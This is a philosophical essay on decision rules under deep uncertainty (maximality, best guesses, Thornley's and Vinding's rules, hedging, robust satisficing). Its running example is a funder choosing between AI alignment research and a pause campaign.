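Robustness screening rejects an intervention that fails under even one probability function. The simplest alternative is to use only one function. The funder gives each outcome a single probability, however shaky, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. If the funder's best guess is a 0.55 chance that a pause would work, the campaign has an expected value of +1, rather than a range from −1 to +3, and it beats saving the money.

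Greaves and MacAskill defend work on AI risk without going quite this far. If they are right that this work saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 on every reasonable function, ten million dollars would save more than 100 lives even on the most pessimistic one, and the funder could act without choosing a single function. But DiGiovanni's four-futures example includes estimates on which a safety programme does net harm, and Greaves and MacAskill would have to show that those estimates are unreasonable. Defenders of best guesses think the funder can act even if nobody shows this.

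### Credences that are easy to change

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees with Greaves and Mogensen that it is too glib to assign a credence to everything and move on. But Lewis thinks the problem is how easily the credence would change. A credence is resilient if more thought would hardly change it, as with a 50% credence that a fair coin will land heads. It is fragile if an hour's thought might change it, as with a credence that economic growth in poor countries is good for the far future.

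This gives Lewis another way to separate simple from complex cluelessness. Nobody will ever work out how to move their body to prevent hurricanes, so there is no point in trying. It is also very hard to say whether growth is good in the long run, but people can improve their guesses about it.

In the pause campaign example, the value of further study depends on how fragile the funder's credence is. If the credence of 0.55 is resilient, the funder expects +1 from the campaign and gains nothing from further study. Suppose instead that a study would move the credence to 0.45 or 0.65, with equal probability. At 0.45 the campaign's expected value is −1, so the funder would keep its money and get 0. At 0.65 it is +3. The average of 0 and +3 is +1.5, half a unit more than the funder expects without the study, so it should be willing to give up as much as that for the study. Lewis thinks effective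 altruists have often made the mistake of refining their estimates of how many deaths bed nets prevent while barely guessing at effects that matter far more.

Someone who has to decide immediately should still follow their best guess. Lewis believes the malaria charity is better overall than Make-A-Wish, mostly because of tentative views about growth and only slightly because of the bed net trials. On this view, it is enough that an option is more likely than not to be better.

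Lewis also objects that representors leave out information. A person might consider both 0.05 and 0.7 possible estimates of the chance of rain and still find one more reasonable than the other, a difference that maximality does not take into account.

A representor can also be almost unaffected by evidence. Suppose one of its probability functions starts as if a coin had already landed heads once and tails once, and another starts as if it had landed heads once and tails 999 times. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the first gives heads an 89% chance on the next toss and the second gives it 8%. Evidence about how bed nets affect population, or how population affects extinction risk, is much weaker than 100 tosses of a coin, so a few functions like the second could keep two charities incomparable forever. A donor could drop those functions, but Lewis thinks it would be ad hoc to exclude them just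 because the available evidence can't change them much.

This objection is strong against very wide representors but weaker against narrower ones, such as the one held by Schoenfield's detective, whom nine more witnesses would have persuaded.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument for sharp probabilities uses two bets on a claim, for example that a pause would lower existential risk. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. A bookmaker offers A, then immediately offers B. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5 overall, so it seems irrational to refuse both, however likely one thinks the claim is.

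If the claim has probability p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p and bet B is worth 25p − 10. For a person whose credences run from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet is worth anything from −5 to +10, so maximality lets them refuse A and then B. A person with a single credence would refuse A only if that credence were at least 0.6, and B only if it were at most 0.4, so they could not refuse both.

The imprecise person can reply that they would plan to take both bets, because the pair is worth +$5 on every function. But Elga's challenge concerns someone who has already refused A. If that person must now accept B, their earlier refusal has changed what they should do, even though it hasn't changed what B pays. Defenders of imprecision have to accept either that past choices can matter in this way or that a rational person may pass up the $5.

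*Should you go with your best guess?* also distinguishes a person's degrees of belief from the odds at which they would bet. A funder might adopt a rule for accepting bets on a claim without believing that the claim has one particular probability.

### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that exploits someone's preferences. The funder starts with the version of the pause campaign that is half a unit better, with a range of −0.5 to +3.5. It can't compare this with saving its money, so it may trade the improved campaign for the money. It can't compare saving with the ordinary campaign either, which has a range of −1 to +3, so it may then trade the money for the ordinary campaign. Maximality permits both trades, but together they leave the funder half a unit worse off on every function.

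Complete preferences prevent this. If saving is at least as good as the improved campaign, it must be better than the ordinary one, so the funder would refuse the second trade.

DiGiovanni replies that the argument, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended, assumes decision-tree separability. This principle requires people to judge each choice only by what can still happen, ignoring earlier choices. DiGiovanni finds the principle far less plausible than his own normative premise. A funder that remembers giving up the improved campaign could refuse the ordinary one.

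Also, although the threat of being pumped might be a reason to pick a precise credence, it doesn't help a funder pick the right one. A funder with a credence of 0.45 that the pause works can't fall for these trades, and neither can one with a credence of 0.65, but the first saves its money and the second campaigns.

### Taking the sugar

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) raised a puzzle about cases where slightly improving one option doesn't settle which to prefer. In a version for the funder, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two envelopes gets the alignment grant, puts the pause grant in the other, and then adds a bonus of half a unit to the left envelope. The funder must choose an envelope without looking inside.

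On the total view, the alignment programme scores +1 on function p and +2.5 on q, while the campaign scores +3 and −1. The left envelope is therefore better on both functions, with an expected value of 2.5 on p and 1.25 on q, compared with 2 and 0.75 for the right envelope.

Suppose the funder could look inside. If the left envelope holds the alignment grant, it scores 1.5 against the right envelope's 3 on p, and 3 against −1 on q. If it holds the pause grant, it scores 3.5 against 1 on p, and −0.5 against 2.5 on q. Either way, the envelopes are incomparable. The funder knows that it would have no preference after looking, yet it prefers the left envelope before looking. That violates the plausible principle that people should defer to their better-informed selves.

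A funder with a single function avoids the conflict. If it gives p and q equal weight, the programme scores 1.75 and the campaign 1, so a funder that knew what the envelopes held would want the one with the alignment grant. That could be either envelope, so the uninformed funder has no single better-informed verdict to defer to.

The imprecise funder could give up the principle of deference and take the left envelope. Ralf Bader supports this in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), arguing that people should compare their chances of getting good outcomes even when some outcomes cannot be compared with others. Taking the left envelope gives the funder the same chance of each grant, plus a bonus.

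*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) gives an argument that this reply doesn't answer. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and would remain so if the artist's life were slightly better. A coin toss will decide which of these lives two people get.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | first person an artist, second a banker | first person a banker, second an artist |
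| Lottery 2 | both artists, with slightly improved lives | both bankers |

Both people should prefer Lottery 2, because each keeps a 50% chance of being a banker and gets a better life as an artist than in Lottery 1. But each possible outcome of Lottery 2 seems incomparable with each possible outcome of Lottery 1. Under a principle Tarsney and colleagues call Negative Dominance, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. If the two lives are incomparable, Negative Dominance conflicts with the principle that a prospect that is better for everyone is better overall.

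Tarsney and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to keep incomparability should probably reject Negative Dominance. Rejecting it is especially natural if "incomparable" means that several complete rankings are reasonable and disagree. If we assign numbers to the lives according to each ranking and add them up, Lottery 2 is better on every ranking by the value of the small improvement. A representor works in much the same way, so an altruist who uses one can prefer Lottery 2 without ranking artists against bankers. But that altruist can't also claim that people should always defer to their better-informed selves.

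The two principles also conflict in some infinite cases without incomparability. Suppose people arrive in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a disaster ruins the lives of the newest group and ends the arrivals. Each time a group arrives, the disaster has a one-in-three chance of striking, so everyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life. But the last group always has one more person than all the earlier groups combined, so if good lives count as +1 and ruined ones as −1, the total is certain to be −1. If the good and ruined lives were swapped, everyone's chances would be worse, but the total would be certain to be +1. At least one of the principles must therefore have exceptions.

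The most important limit for the funder is that these lotteries have known probabilities. If the argument works, it shows that outcomes are comparable, but not that there is one correct probability of a pause working. DiGiovanni similarly objects that deference principles don't establish which of two options has better expected consequences, or why.

### Whether one number is arbitrary

Greaves has wondered whether people reject precise numbers only because they feel uncomfortable committing to one. DiGiovanni answers that he objects to choosing one estimate when nothing favours it over many others, not to making difficult estimates. He also rejects the argument that, because people have to choose something, no two options can be incomparable. Having to choose doesn't create an impartial reason for either option.

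Lewis argues that maximality is arbitrary too, because people have only a dim idea of which functions belong in their representor, and the verdict can depend on a single one. Suppose a project scores +1 on 99 functions, and someone adds one on which it scores −5. The average falls only to +0.94, but under maximality the project is no longer better than nothing. This does show that maximality is more sensitive than averaging to odd estimates. But averaging requires deciding how much weight each function deserves, which DiGiovanni considers arbitrary.

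Michael Dickens, in an August 2026 essay for the EA Forum's Cluelessness Critiques Week, argues that a guess can be well founded even if nobody can explain what it is based on. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. Dickens accepts that an estimate of whether a pause would help may swing back and forth during an hour of reflection, but he describes this as one credence that keeps changing. The person should act on its latest value when time runs out.

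The comparison with mathematics would be more convincing if altruists could check their answers. Proofs and counterexamples eventually show which mathematicians had good hunches, but nobody has ever found out whether a hunch about the total consequences of an action was right.

### What a forecasting record can show

Lewis replies to this kind of doubt that rough guesses do well on questions people can check. In December 2017 a forecasting site posted a question about whether any EU country besides the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone by the start of 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about politics in most of the 27 countries and answered 10%, and none of them scheduled one. A forecaster with imprecise credences from 0.05 to 0.6 couldn't even have said that an even-money bet against a referendum was better than no bet, because the bet's expected value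 per dollar ranged from −0.2 to +0.9.

Lewis has answered many such questions, which is better evidence than one answer that could have been lucky. On the site's scoring scale, 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. Lewis averages about 0.23, and the median forecaster on the same questions about 0.32.

Lewis thinks predicting the far future is a harder version of the problem short-term forecasters face. In 2019, forecasters had to estimate whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff. When anonymous sources reported that he was on shaky ground, forecasters had no formula for deciding whether to raise the chance of his leaving from 10% to 11% or to 67%. They had to combine several doubtful chains of inference and, like altruists, might have missed the most important consideration. Dickens adds that if forecasting success up to 2025 is evidence about 2027,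 it should also be some evidence about longer periods.

DiGiovanni grants that this is weak evidence in favour of trusting people's guesses. But he also points to biases that affect which hypotheses occur to people, and he sees no clear way to weigh these biases against the evidence. It would be enough for Lewis if a guess were right slightly more often than chance, but a biased guess could be right slightly less often than chance.

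Short-run accuracy helps with some parts of the problem. Forecasters could learn within a few years whether safety research speeds up AI development. Whether faster development is good for the next thousand years is a separate question. In the earlier example, a perfect answer to the first question did not narrow the range of long-run effects. A good forecasting record is therefore much better support for a project meant to prevent a catastrophe by 2030 than for one meant to improve what happens centuries later.

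DiGiovanni has suggested getting better evidence by testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered crucial considerations at different rates. Researchers could then see which methods still perform well as such discoveries become more common.

### A simulation of clueless agents

Another 2026 competition entry, *The Learning Trap*, used simulated agents to test the practical case for acting on best guesses. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote all of it, including the argument and the code. The software engineer who entered it chose the topic from several the model proposed, reproduced the results and endorsed the argument.

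In the first simulation, each agent made 500 choices among ten interventions, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0. After choosing an intervention, the agent got noisy feedback about it. Over 300 runs, an agent with precise probabilities scored about 661 on average. An agent with a representor that picked at random among the options maximality allowed scored about 670, which is no real difference. A third agent had the same representor but took the safe option unless an intervention beat it on every probability function in the representor. This agent never tried an intervention, so it learned nothing about them and scored exactly 0.

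So having a single number gives no advantage in the simulation. The harmful mistake was treating incomparability as a reason to do nothing. DiGiovanni pointed out in reply that he had never recommended inaction, and that people can have other reasons for acting when impartial altruism doesn't settle what to do.

The second simulation removed the feedback. In each of 200,000 trials, agents made a single choice between two actions, one good and one equally bad. Those who acted on a best guess averaged +0.001, the same as those who flipped a coin. But the design made the guesses unrelated to the truth, and Lewis denies that human guesses are like this. If the guesses had a correlation of 0.1 with the truth, the same set-up would yield about +0.08 per choice, and a correlation of −0.1 would yield about −0.08.

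In the third model, an agent chooses between staying with a familiar project, worth 1 per round, and trying an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar project is worth 2 per round if it turns out well. If it turns out badly, it does 50 units of harm once and the agent goes back to the familiar project. With T rounds, trying the unfamiliar project has the higher expected value when the chance that it turns out well is above 51 ÷ (T + 51), which is 34% for 100 rounds and 9% for 500. An agent whose credence that it will turn out well runs from 0.15 to 0.9 should therefore try it if there are 500 rounds, because doing so has the higher expected value under every probability function the agent holds.

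DiGiovanni objected that nobody knows how many rounds there are. At a credence of 0.15, exploring is worthwhile only if there are more than 289 rounds, so an agent that considers 250 a reasonable estimate again cannot compare the options. He also objected that the model makes learning too easy, because one visit reveals whether the new project is good. Real altruists who discover a new consideration may still be missing others that would reverse their conclusion.

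### What the funder would do

If the funder gives p and q equal weight and accepts the total view, the alignment programme scores 1.75, the pause campaign 1 and the accident register 0.25, so the funder backs alignment research. If it raises the weight on p to 0.63, the programme still leads by 1.56 to 1.52. At 0.64 the campaign leads by 1.56 to 1.54 and gets the whole ten million dollars. By the funder's own estimate, this switch matters little, because the two options are almost equally good.

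Adding the suffering-focused view makes the choice also depend on how much credence the funder gives each moral view. Unlike robustness screening, acting on a best guess requires a common unit of value for the two views. If the units in the original table are comparable, a funder with 60% credence in the total view prefers the campaign, by 0.80 to 0.69, and one with 70% credence prefers the programme, by 0.96 to 0.85.

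Long-run effects can produce much larger reversals. Suppose the alignment programme also has a long-run effect of either +100 or −100. If the funder thinks these equally likely, the effect adds nothing and the programme still scores 1.75. If the funder lowers its credence in the good outcome from 50% to 49%, the effect subtracts 2 and the programme scores −0.25. The funder should then switch to the pause campaign, which still scores 1. It's hard to imagine what evidence would justify 50% rather than 49%.

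Lewis would probably advise the funder to study the question first. If a study were equally likely to move the credence to 40% or 60%, the funder would choose the campaign at 40%, scoring 1, and the programme at 60%, scoring 21.75. The average is about 11.4, so the study is worth about 9.6 units, more than five times the value of funding the programme straight away. If no study could move the credence, studying the question would be worth nothing, and the funder should back the programme based on the original 50%.

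## Decision rules that need less than unanimity

A funder that acts on a best guess may have to defend a credence of 50% against one of 49%. Maximality avoids this problem, but one function that ranks the options differently can stop the funder from preferring any of them. Several rules keep the representor but require less than full agreement among its members. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed one such rule and Magnus Vinding another. Thornley won the EA Forum's essay competition, and Vinding shared second place (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 29 August 2026).

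### A coin toss that beats a sure thing

Thornley imagines someone so clueless about a claim X that their credence in it runs from below 0.01 to above 0.99. They can save 100 people if X is true, save 100 people if X is false, or save one person for sure.

Maximality permits all three options. Betting on X saves only half a life in expectation if X has a probability of 0.005, and betting against X does equally badly if the probability is 0.995, so neither bet beats saving one person for certain on every probability function. But saving one person for certain isn't the best option on any function, because whatever the probability of X, one of the bets saves at least 50 people in expectation. Thornley thinks it would be wrong to save just the one person. If that's right, people can have good reason to prefer a bet to the certain option even though neither bet beats it on every function, and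 DiGiovanni's normative premise is false.

Someone who doesn't share that intuition can toss a fair coin, betting on X if it lands heads and against X if it lands tails. If X has probability x, the number of people this plan saves in expectation is

(0.5 × 100x) + (0.5 × 100(1 − x)) = 50.

DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in impartially preferring any action to any other. Thornley replies that this overlooks random mixtures of actions. With the coin toss, the x cancels out, so the toss beats saving one person for certain by 50 to 1 on every function, and maximality itself now forbids saving the one person.

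More generally, the economist David Pearce showed in 1984 that if an option isn't best on any function, some random mixture of the other options beats it on every function. This holds when the list of options is finite and the representor is closed and contains every average of its members. And if an option is uniquely best on even one function, no alternative or mixture of alternatives beats it on all of them. Thornley therefore proposes ruling out any option that is best on no function and allowing any option that is uniquely best on at least one.

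To follow this rule, a person can pick any function in their representor and choose the option that is best according to it. Thornley suggests picking the function they would use if forced to name numbers, and admits that this is almost the same as acting on a best guess. A commenter thought the difference was large, because the rule lets people use one function today and another tomorrow.

That freedom makes the money pump possible again. Saving the money is better than the improved campaign on the function that gives a pause a 0.45 chance of working, and the ordinary campaign is better than saving on the function that gives it 0.65. The rule therefore permits both trades, and the funder again ends up half a unit worse off. A funder that sticks to one function avoids this loss, but the rule doesn't require this.

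### Finding the options that are best nowhere

Thornley's real-life example of an option that is best nowhere is giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. A donor could also give $4.99 or $5.01. To rank $5 above both, the donor would need some reason to believe in an effect that starts at exactly $5, and it's hard to see how reflecting on their present evidence could supply one. By his general test, an option is best nowhere if reflection couldn't lead someone to rank it above all its near variants.

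A commenter pointed out that the test shows at most that $5 isn't *uniquely* best, while Pearce's result concerns options that are always strictly worse than something else. If a cent makes no difference, $5 could tie for best. Thornley conceded the point and gave his own counterexample. He added a fourth option to the original three, saving 50 people for sure. This option is never uniquely best, since at best it ties with the two bets, when X has a probability of exactly 0.5. But no mixture beats it, because the coin toss also saves exactly 50.

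He now thinks people have to ask whether reflection could lead them to judge an option at least as good as everything else they could do. He believes the answer for the $5 donation is no, but says this test is much harder to run.

Buhler had asked why the original test wouldn't rule out every donation to every charity. Thornley answered that extreme options, such as giving away all one's money, can pass because they have a variant on only one side. But the test can rule out even these if a donor treats giving everything now and giving everything a millisecond later as different acts. So the answer depends on how finely people divide up their options, which the rule doesn't specify.

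Clifton, one of the competition's judges, liked the argument but thought that being best on one function is very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI lab might be the single best option on one function and terrible on another, on which the best option is to leave and campaign for a pause. Suppose staying scores +60 on the first function and −50 on the second, campaigning scores the reverse, and an ordinary job outside AI scores 0 on both. A coin toss between staying and campaigning scores +5 on both functions, so Thornley's rule forbids the ordinary job and permits either staying or campaigning. Clifton is reluctant to let such weak support override other moral views, which may well favour the ordinary job. Thornley replied that the ban applies only within the impartial view. An impartial view also requires pushing one person in front of a trolley to save five,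 but someone who weighs several moral views may still refuse.

Clifton also doubts that anyone must prefer the coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the person must choose between staying and the ordinary job, which are incomparable. They know in advance that their reason for following the plan will disappear as soon as they have to carry it out.

Thornley answers that randomising can sometimes be better than either result. If a benefit can go to Amy or to Bobby, tossing a coin is fairer than just giving it to Bobby. That works for fairness but doesn't obviously carry over to a career choice. He also raises a stranger implication of his principles. If another option wastes the person's time and scores −1 on both functions, a lottery with a 20% chance of staying, a 20% chance of campaigning and a 60% chance of wasting time scores (0.2 × 60) − (0.2 × 50) − 0.6 = +1.4 on both. The lottery beats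 the ordinary job on both functions, even though its most likely result, wasting time, is worse than the ordinary job on both.

The rule is also least useful where the funder most needs help. Suppose the alignment programme and the pause campaign each have long-run effects worth anything from −100 to +100. The representor then presumably includes a function on which both turn out badly and saving is better than either. The rule therefore permits the funder to do any of the three.

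### Preferring by degrees

Vinding attacks maximality because a single outlying function can block a choice. For example, a group of people might face a lifetime of torture, and someone could either do nothing or take an action that prevents all of the torture on almost every function but adds a nanosecond of it on one. Under maximality, the two options are incomparable. If slight new evidence then shifts that one function so that the action prevents a nanosecond of torture instead of adding one, the action suddenly becomes better outright. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) had made a similar complaint about the power of individual functions in *Tough enough?*, so one of the judges already had some sympathy with it.

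Vinding thinks that preferences should come in degrees, as beliefs do. He offers a simple formula as an illustration, without claiming that it is the best one. If A beats B on every function, A is better to degree 1. Otherwise the degree is

(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) ÷ (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range).

On the total view, the alignment programme runs from +1 to +2.5, with a midpoint of 1.75 and a half-width of 0.75. The campaign runs from −1 to +3, with a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 2. Dividing the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the half-widths gives the degree to which the programme is better, 0.75 ÷ 2.75 = 0.27. A funder could use that number to help decide how much to bet on the programme and how much to spend on finding out more.

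The formula removes the abrupt change in maximality's verdict when the bottom of a range crosses zero. An action with a range from −0.001 to +1,000 is better than doing nothing to degree 0.999998, and raising the bottom of the range to +0.001 increases the degree to 1. The formula also gives weight to a small known benefit. Adding a benefit of +1 to long-run effects that range from −100 to +100 gives a degree of 0.01, whereas under maximality the benefit would make no difference.

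Vinding favors the midpoint, arguing that any other point would build in optimism or pessimism and that the midpoint minimizes the largest possible error. He grants that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks it is less arbitrary than insisting on unanimity.

Clifton found a worse problem, which is that the formula can reverse its ranking of two options when the same background is added to both. In an example Vinding gave in reply, A and B have these scores on four functions, and the background is worth −1, −1, +1 and +1.

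| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A starts out better than B to degree 0.5 and ends up worse to degree 0.5, although the difference between them on each function hasn't changed. The background might be how well an alien civilisation fares, which neither project can affect. A funder would then have to form a view about that civilisation before choosing between two research grants.

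Vinding thinks this may be a real disagreement about what matters rather than a defect. If people should compare the total outcomes they expect, the background is part of the total. He adds that the reversal can happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and that he finds what maximality implies about the torture case harder to accept.

Clifton suggested a repair that ignores the background, which is to take the midpoint of the *differences* between two options. In the table, those differences run from −1 to +1 with or without the background, so A and B tie both times. But this rule can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose that on three functions A scores 1, 1 and −2, B scores −1, 2 and −1, and C scores 0 throughout. The differences between A and B are 2, −1 and −1, with a midpoint of +0.5, so A beats B. By the same margin, B beats C and C beats A. Clifton isn't sure that graded preferences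 have to avoid cycles, and it remains unclear what a funder with cyclic preferences should do.

DiGiovanni, also a judge, was fairly sympathetic to the criticism of maximality, but he objected that we are clueless about the endpoints too. When he tries to weigh everything that might follow from a real choice, he sees no reason to think that the top of the range is further from zero than the bottom. With long-run effects included, the alignment programme runs from −99 to +102.5, which makes it better than saving to degree 0.017. If the top were +98 instead, the midpoint would be −0.5 and saving would rank higher under the formula. A funder would therefore need to know the endpoints to within about two per cent of the range's 200-unit width, and nobody claims to know them that well.

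Vinding accepts that close cases stay unclear, but expects far fewer of them than under maximality. He also proposes comparing the best-supported strategy with the one that looks worst, since the gap between them should be larger but the comparison need not be any vaguer. He considers research and saving the best-supported strategies, but DiGiovanni sets a high burden of proof for exempting any strategy from cluelessness.

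Mogensen, the third judge, wasn't sure what a degree of preference is. Whether the funder should prefer the programme to saving looks like a yes-or-no question, and at some point the funder has to decide whether to fund the programme.

### Trimming the edges

Another entry in the competition proposes a smaller change, trimmed maximality, which ignores the functions in a small margin at each edge of the representor and requires only the rest to agree. DiGiovanni admits that the boundary of a representor is vague, and that he can't say why a credence should run from 0.45 to 0.65 rather than from 0.42 to 0.66. Yet under maximality, a single function on that boundary can decide the verdict.

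The pause campaign's expected value is 20p − 10, where p is the chance that a pause works. Cutting 0.04 from each end of the range from 0.45 to 0.65 leaves 0.49 to 0.61. The campaign's lowest expected value is then −0.2, and it remains incomparable with saving. Cutting 0.06 from each end leaves 0.51 to 0.59 and a lowest expected value of +0.2, so the campaign beats saving. With the slightly wider starting range, the same cut leaves a lowest expected value of −0.4, so the campaign does not beat saving.

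Trimming therefore moves the cliff without removing it. The entry concedes that nothing fixes the right amount to trim, but replies that trimming nothing is also a choice, one that gives the least plausible functions as much power as the most plausible. That reply is fair when a single outlier disagrees with a core that otherwise agrees, but it doesn't address the cases that worry DiGiovanni. Cutting a tenth from each end of a range from −100 to +100 leaves −80 to +80, which still includes both positive and negative values. The entry itself expects many comparisons about the far future to stay undecided because the core functions disagree with each other. A commenter asked for one action that the trimmed rule would recommend, and nobody in the discussion gave one.

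### Spreading the money

A foundation with ten million dollars doesn't need Thornley's coin, since it can fund both bets. Suppose one project scores −1 on p and +2 on q, and another scores +2 on p and −1 on q. Each project is harmful on one estimate, but funding both scores +1 on each.

St. Jules (2020), in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, works this out for three causes that have side effects on one another. Helping poor people may lead them to eat more meat, and nobody knows whether helping farmed animals is good or bad for wild animals. The invented figures show the effect of one unit of spending.

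| | Humans | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty relief | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| Farmed-animal work | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| Wild-animal work | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| One unit, four units and five units | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Each project on its own might harm somebody, but the mixture in the last row helps all three groups even in the worst case the ranges allow. For humans, that worst case is 100 − (4 × 10) − (5 × 10) = 10.

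A commenter pointed out that this depends heavily on keeping the columns apart. If a person can add them up on one scale, and all the worst cases can happen together, the mixture's worst total is a weighted sum of the worst totals of its parts, so it can't be positive unless one of those is already positive. In the example, wild-animal work has a worst total of 100 − 10 − 10 = +80, so it beats inaction without hedging. Hedging therefore adds something when the person can't put the columns on one scale, for instance because they don't know how to compare a chicken's suffering with a human's, or when the worst cases exclude each other, as with the two projects on p and q. St. Jules accepted this, and admitted that harms which cancel exactly are unrealistic.

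Interventions whose side effects partly cancel are easier to find. A campaign that raises the price of fish may lead people to eat more chicken, and one that raises the price of chicken may do the reverse, so running both campaigns together can reduce consumption of both animals.

On the funder's original table, with two moral views and two probability functions, no split between the alignment programme and the pause campaign passes the screening test, because both score below zero on the suffering-focused view with q. If the funder instead puts 10% into the campaign and 90% into the accident register, and the scores scale with the money, the mixture passes, scoring +0.57 and +0.08 on the total view and about +0.29 and +0.04 on the suffering-focused view. The campaign's share can rise to just under a sixth before the mixture fails. So a project that fails the test alone can still be part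 of a spending programme that passes.

St. Jules thinks rationality requires avoiding any portfolio that another one beats, but that choosing one that beats inaction on every worldview is only a personal preference. A consequentialist has no obvious reason to treat inaction as special.

Hedging doesn't help on a view with absolute constraints, where a good deed doesn't make up for a violation and a portfolio that contains one forbidden project is itself forbidden. Long-run effects also limit hedging. If the programme could score −99 and the campaign −101 on the same function, splitting the money evenly between them would score −100 on that function. To hedge against an effect, the funder has to know what would push the other way, and it can't know this for consequences that nobody has thought of.

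### Good enough in most futures

Analysts who advise governments on climate or water policy have long faced a milder form of this problem. Many of them use robust decision-making, a method that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed around 2000. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computers to stress-test strategies over a huge number of plausible futures rather than to make better predictions.

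In a 2000 study, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. They built a simulated economy in which households and firms chose how to use energy. Nobody knew the right values for many of its parameters, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations that represented the full range. They then varied the five most important parameters and recorded each policy's regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best policy in that future. The combination did better than the tax alone when people's preferences varied and the technology became cheaper or better understood as more people adopted it. Analysts who use this method finish by searching the full range for futures in which the favoured policy fails.

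The method is usually paired with robust satisficing, a rule that favours options that do acceptably well across a wide range of futures or probability functions over those that do best on one. Mogensen and Thorstad analysed the rule philosophically and found two points where applying it requires a judgement.

Whoever is making the decision seems to have to judge what counts as acceptable, since the technical literature gives no threshold for how small a regret must be. The choice of threshold can change the result. If the funder on the total view accepts anything that scores at least +0.5, the programme is acceptable on both p and q and the campaign only on p, so the programme wins. If the funder demands +2, the programme is acceptable only on q and the campaign only on p, so neither wins. For AI, the people affected would set very different thresholds. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of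 extinction, but many of the people who would share that risk wouldn't. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts and participants to work out robust solutions together, which gives more people a say in the threshold but doesn't determine what it should be.

Mogensen and Thorstad argue for a fixed standard rather than one based on regret. Suppose the funder accepts a regret of up to 2. The programme's regrets are 2 on p and 0 on q, so it passes on both, while the campaign's are 0 and 3.5, so it passes only on p. Then someone proposes a scheme that scores +4 on p and −10 on q. The programme's regret on p rises to 3 and, like the campaign, it now passes on only one, because of a scheme that the funder would never choose. A fixed standard prevents this. It also fits the idea of a catastrophe better, since a runaway greenhouse effect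 would be catastrophic even if nobody could have avoided it.

They compare the rule to approval voting, with probability functions as voters that can each approve any number of options. Under a rival rule, each function votes only for the option it ranks highest. If 60% of functions rank a mixed climate policy highest and 40% a tax, the mixed policy wins. But splitting the mixed policy into two slightly different versions could divide its votes 30–30, and the tax would then win. Approval voting with a fixed standard avoids this problem. That is also an advantage over Thornley's rule, because listing a $5 donation and a $4.99 donation as separate options doesn't change whether either is good enough.

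Counting votes requires a second judgement, about how to count them. The campaign scores at least +0.5 when p is 0.525 or more, which covers 62.5% of the range from 0.45 to 0.65 if the range is measured by probability, but 72% if it is measured by odds. Someone has to choose the measure, and a measure over probability functions looks very like the single probability that the approach was meant to avoid.

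Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a measure is a probability only if exactly one of the functions is correct, and that many defenders of representors deny that any of them is. They aren't sure this reply will persuade people, since analysts who use the method often talk as if there were a correct probability that nobody knows. The reply fails altogether when the analysts count futures instead of functions, because exactly one future will happen. They end the paper by noting that some other voting rule might do better still.

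The simulations also cover only what their designers included, since all 1,611 combinations were settings of the same model. A similar exercise for AI could vary how fast capabilities grow or how many companies compete, but it would still leave out whatever DiGiovanni's catch-all is meant to cover.

Even so, a fixed standard, unlike robustness screening, also applies to inaction. Suppose the funder's standard is an 85% chance that humanity survives AI. If the chance is 80% when the funder saves its money, saving does not meet it. A programme that brings the chance to between 78% and 90% meets the standard on some functions, so it does better than saving despite the risk that it backfires. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend something close to this in spirit. They want the United States to put avoiding a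 strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and to keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

### What each rule tells the funder

The table applies the rules to a funder that accepts the total view and can save its money, back the programme or back the campaign. The middle column uses only the scores on p, q and the functions between them. The last column adds long-run effects for each project, worth anything from −100 to +100.

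| Rule | Foreseeable effects only | With long-run effects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | programme or campaign | anything |
| Thornley's rule | programme or campaign | anything, if both projects do badly on some function |
| Vinding's formula | programme, by 0.27 over the campaign | programme, by 0.004 over the campaign and 0.017 over saving |
| Trimmed maximality | programme or campaign, unless the funder trims over 36% from each end | anything, unless it trims about 49% from each end |
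| Hedging | any split with under 71% in the campaign beats saving | no split is sure to beat saving, unless the long-run effects offset each other |
| Robust satisficing, with +0.5 as acceptable | programme | programme, acceptable on 50.6% of its range against the campaign's 50.2%, if the funder weights each range evenly |

The rules that still pick a winner in the last column do so by margins far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about the ranges.

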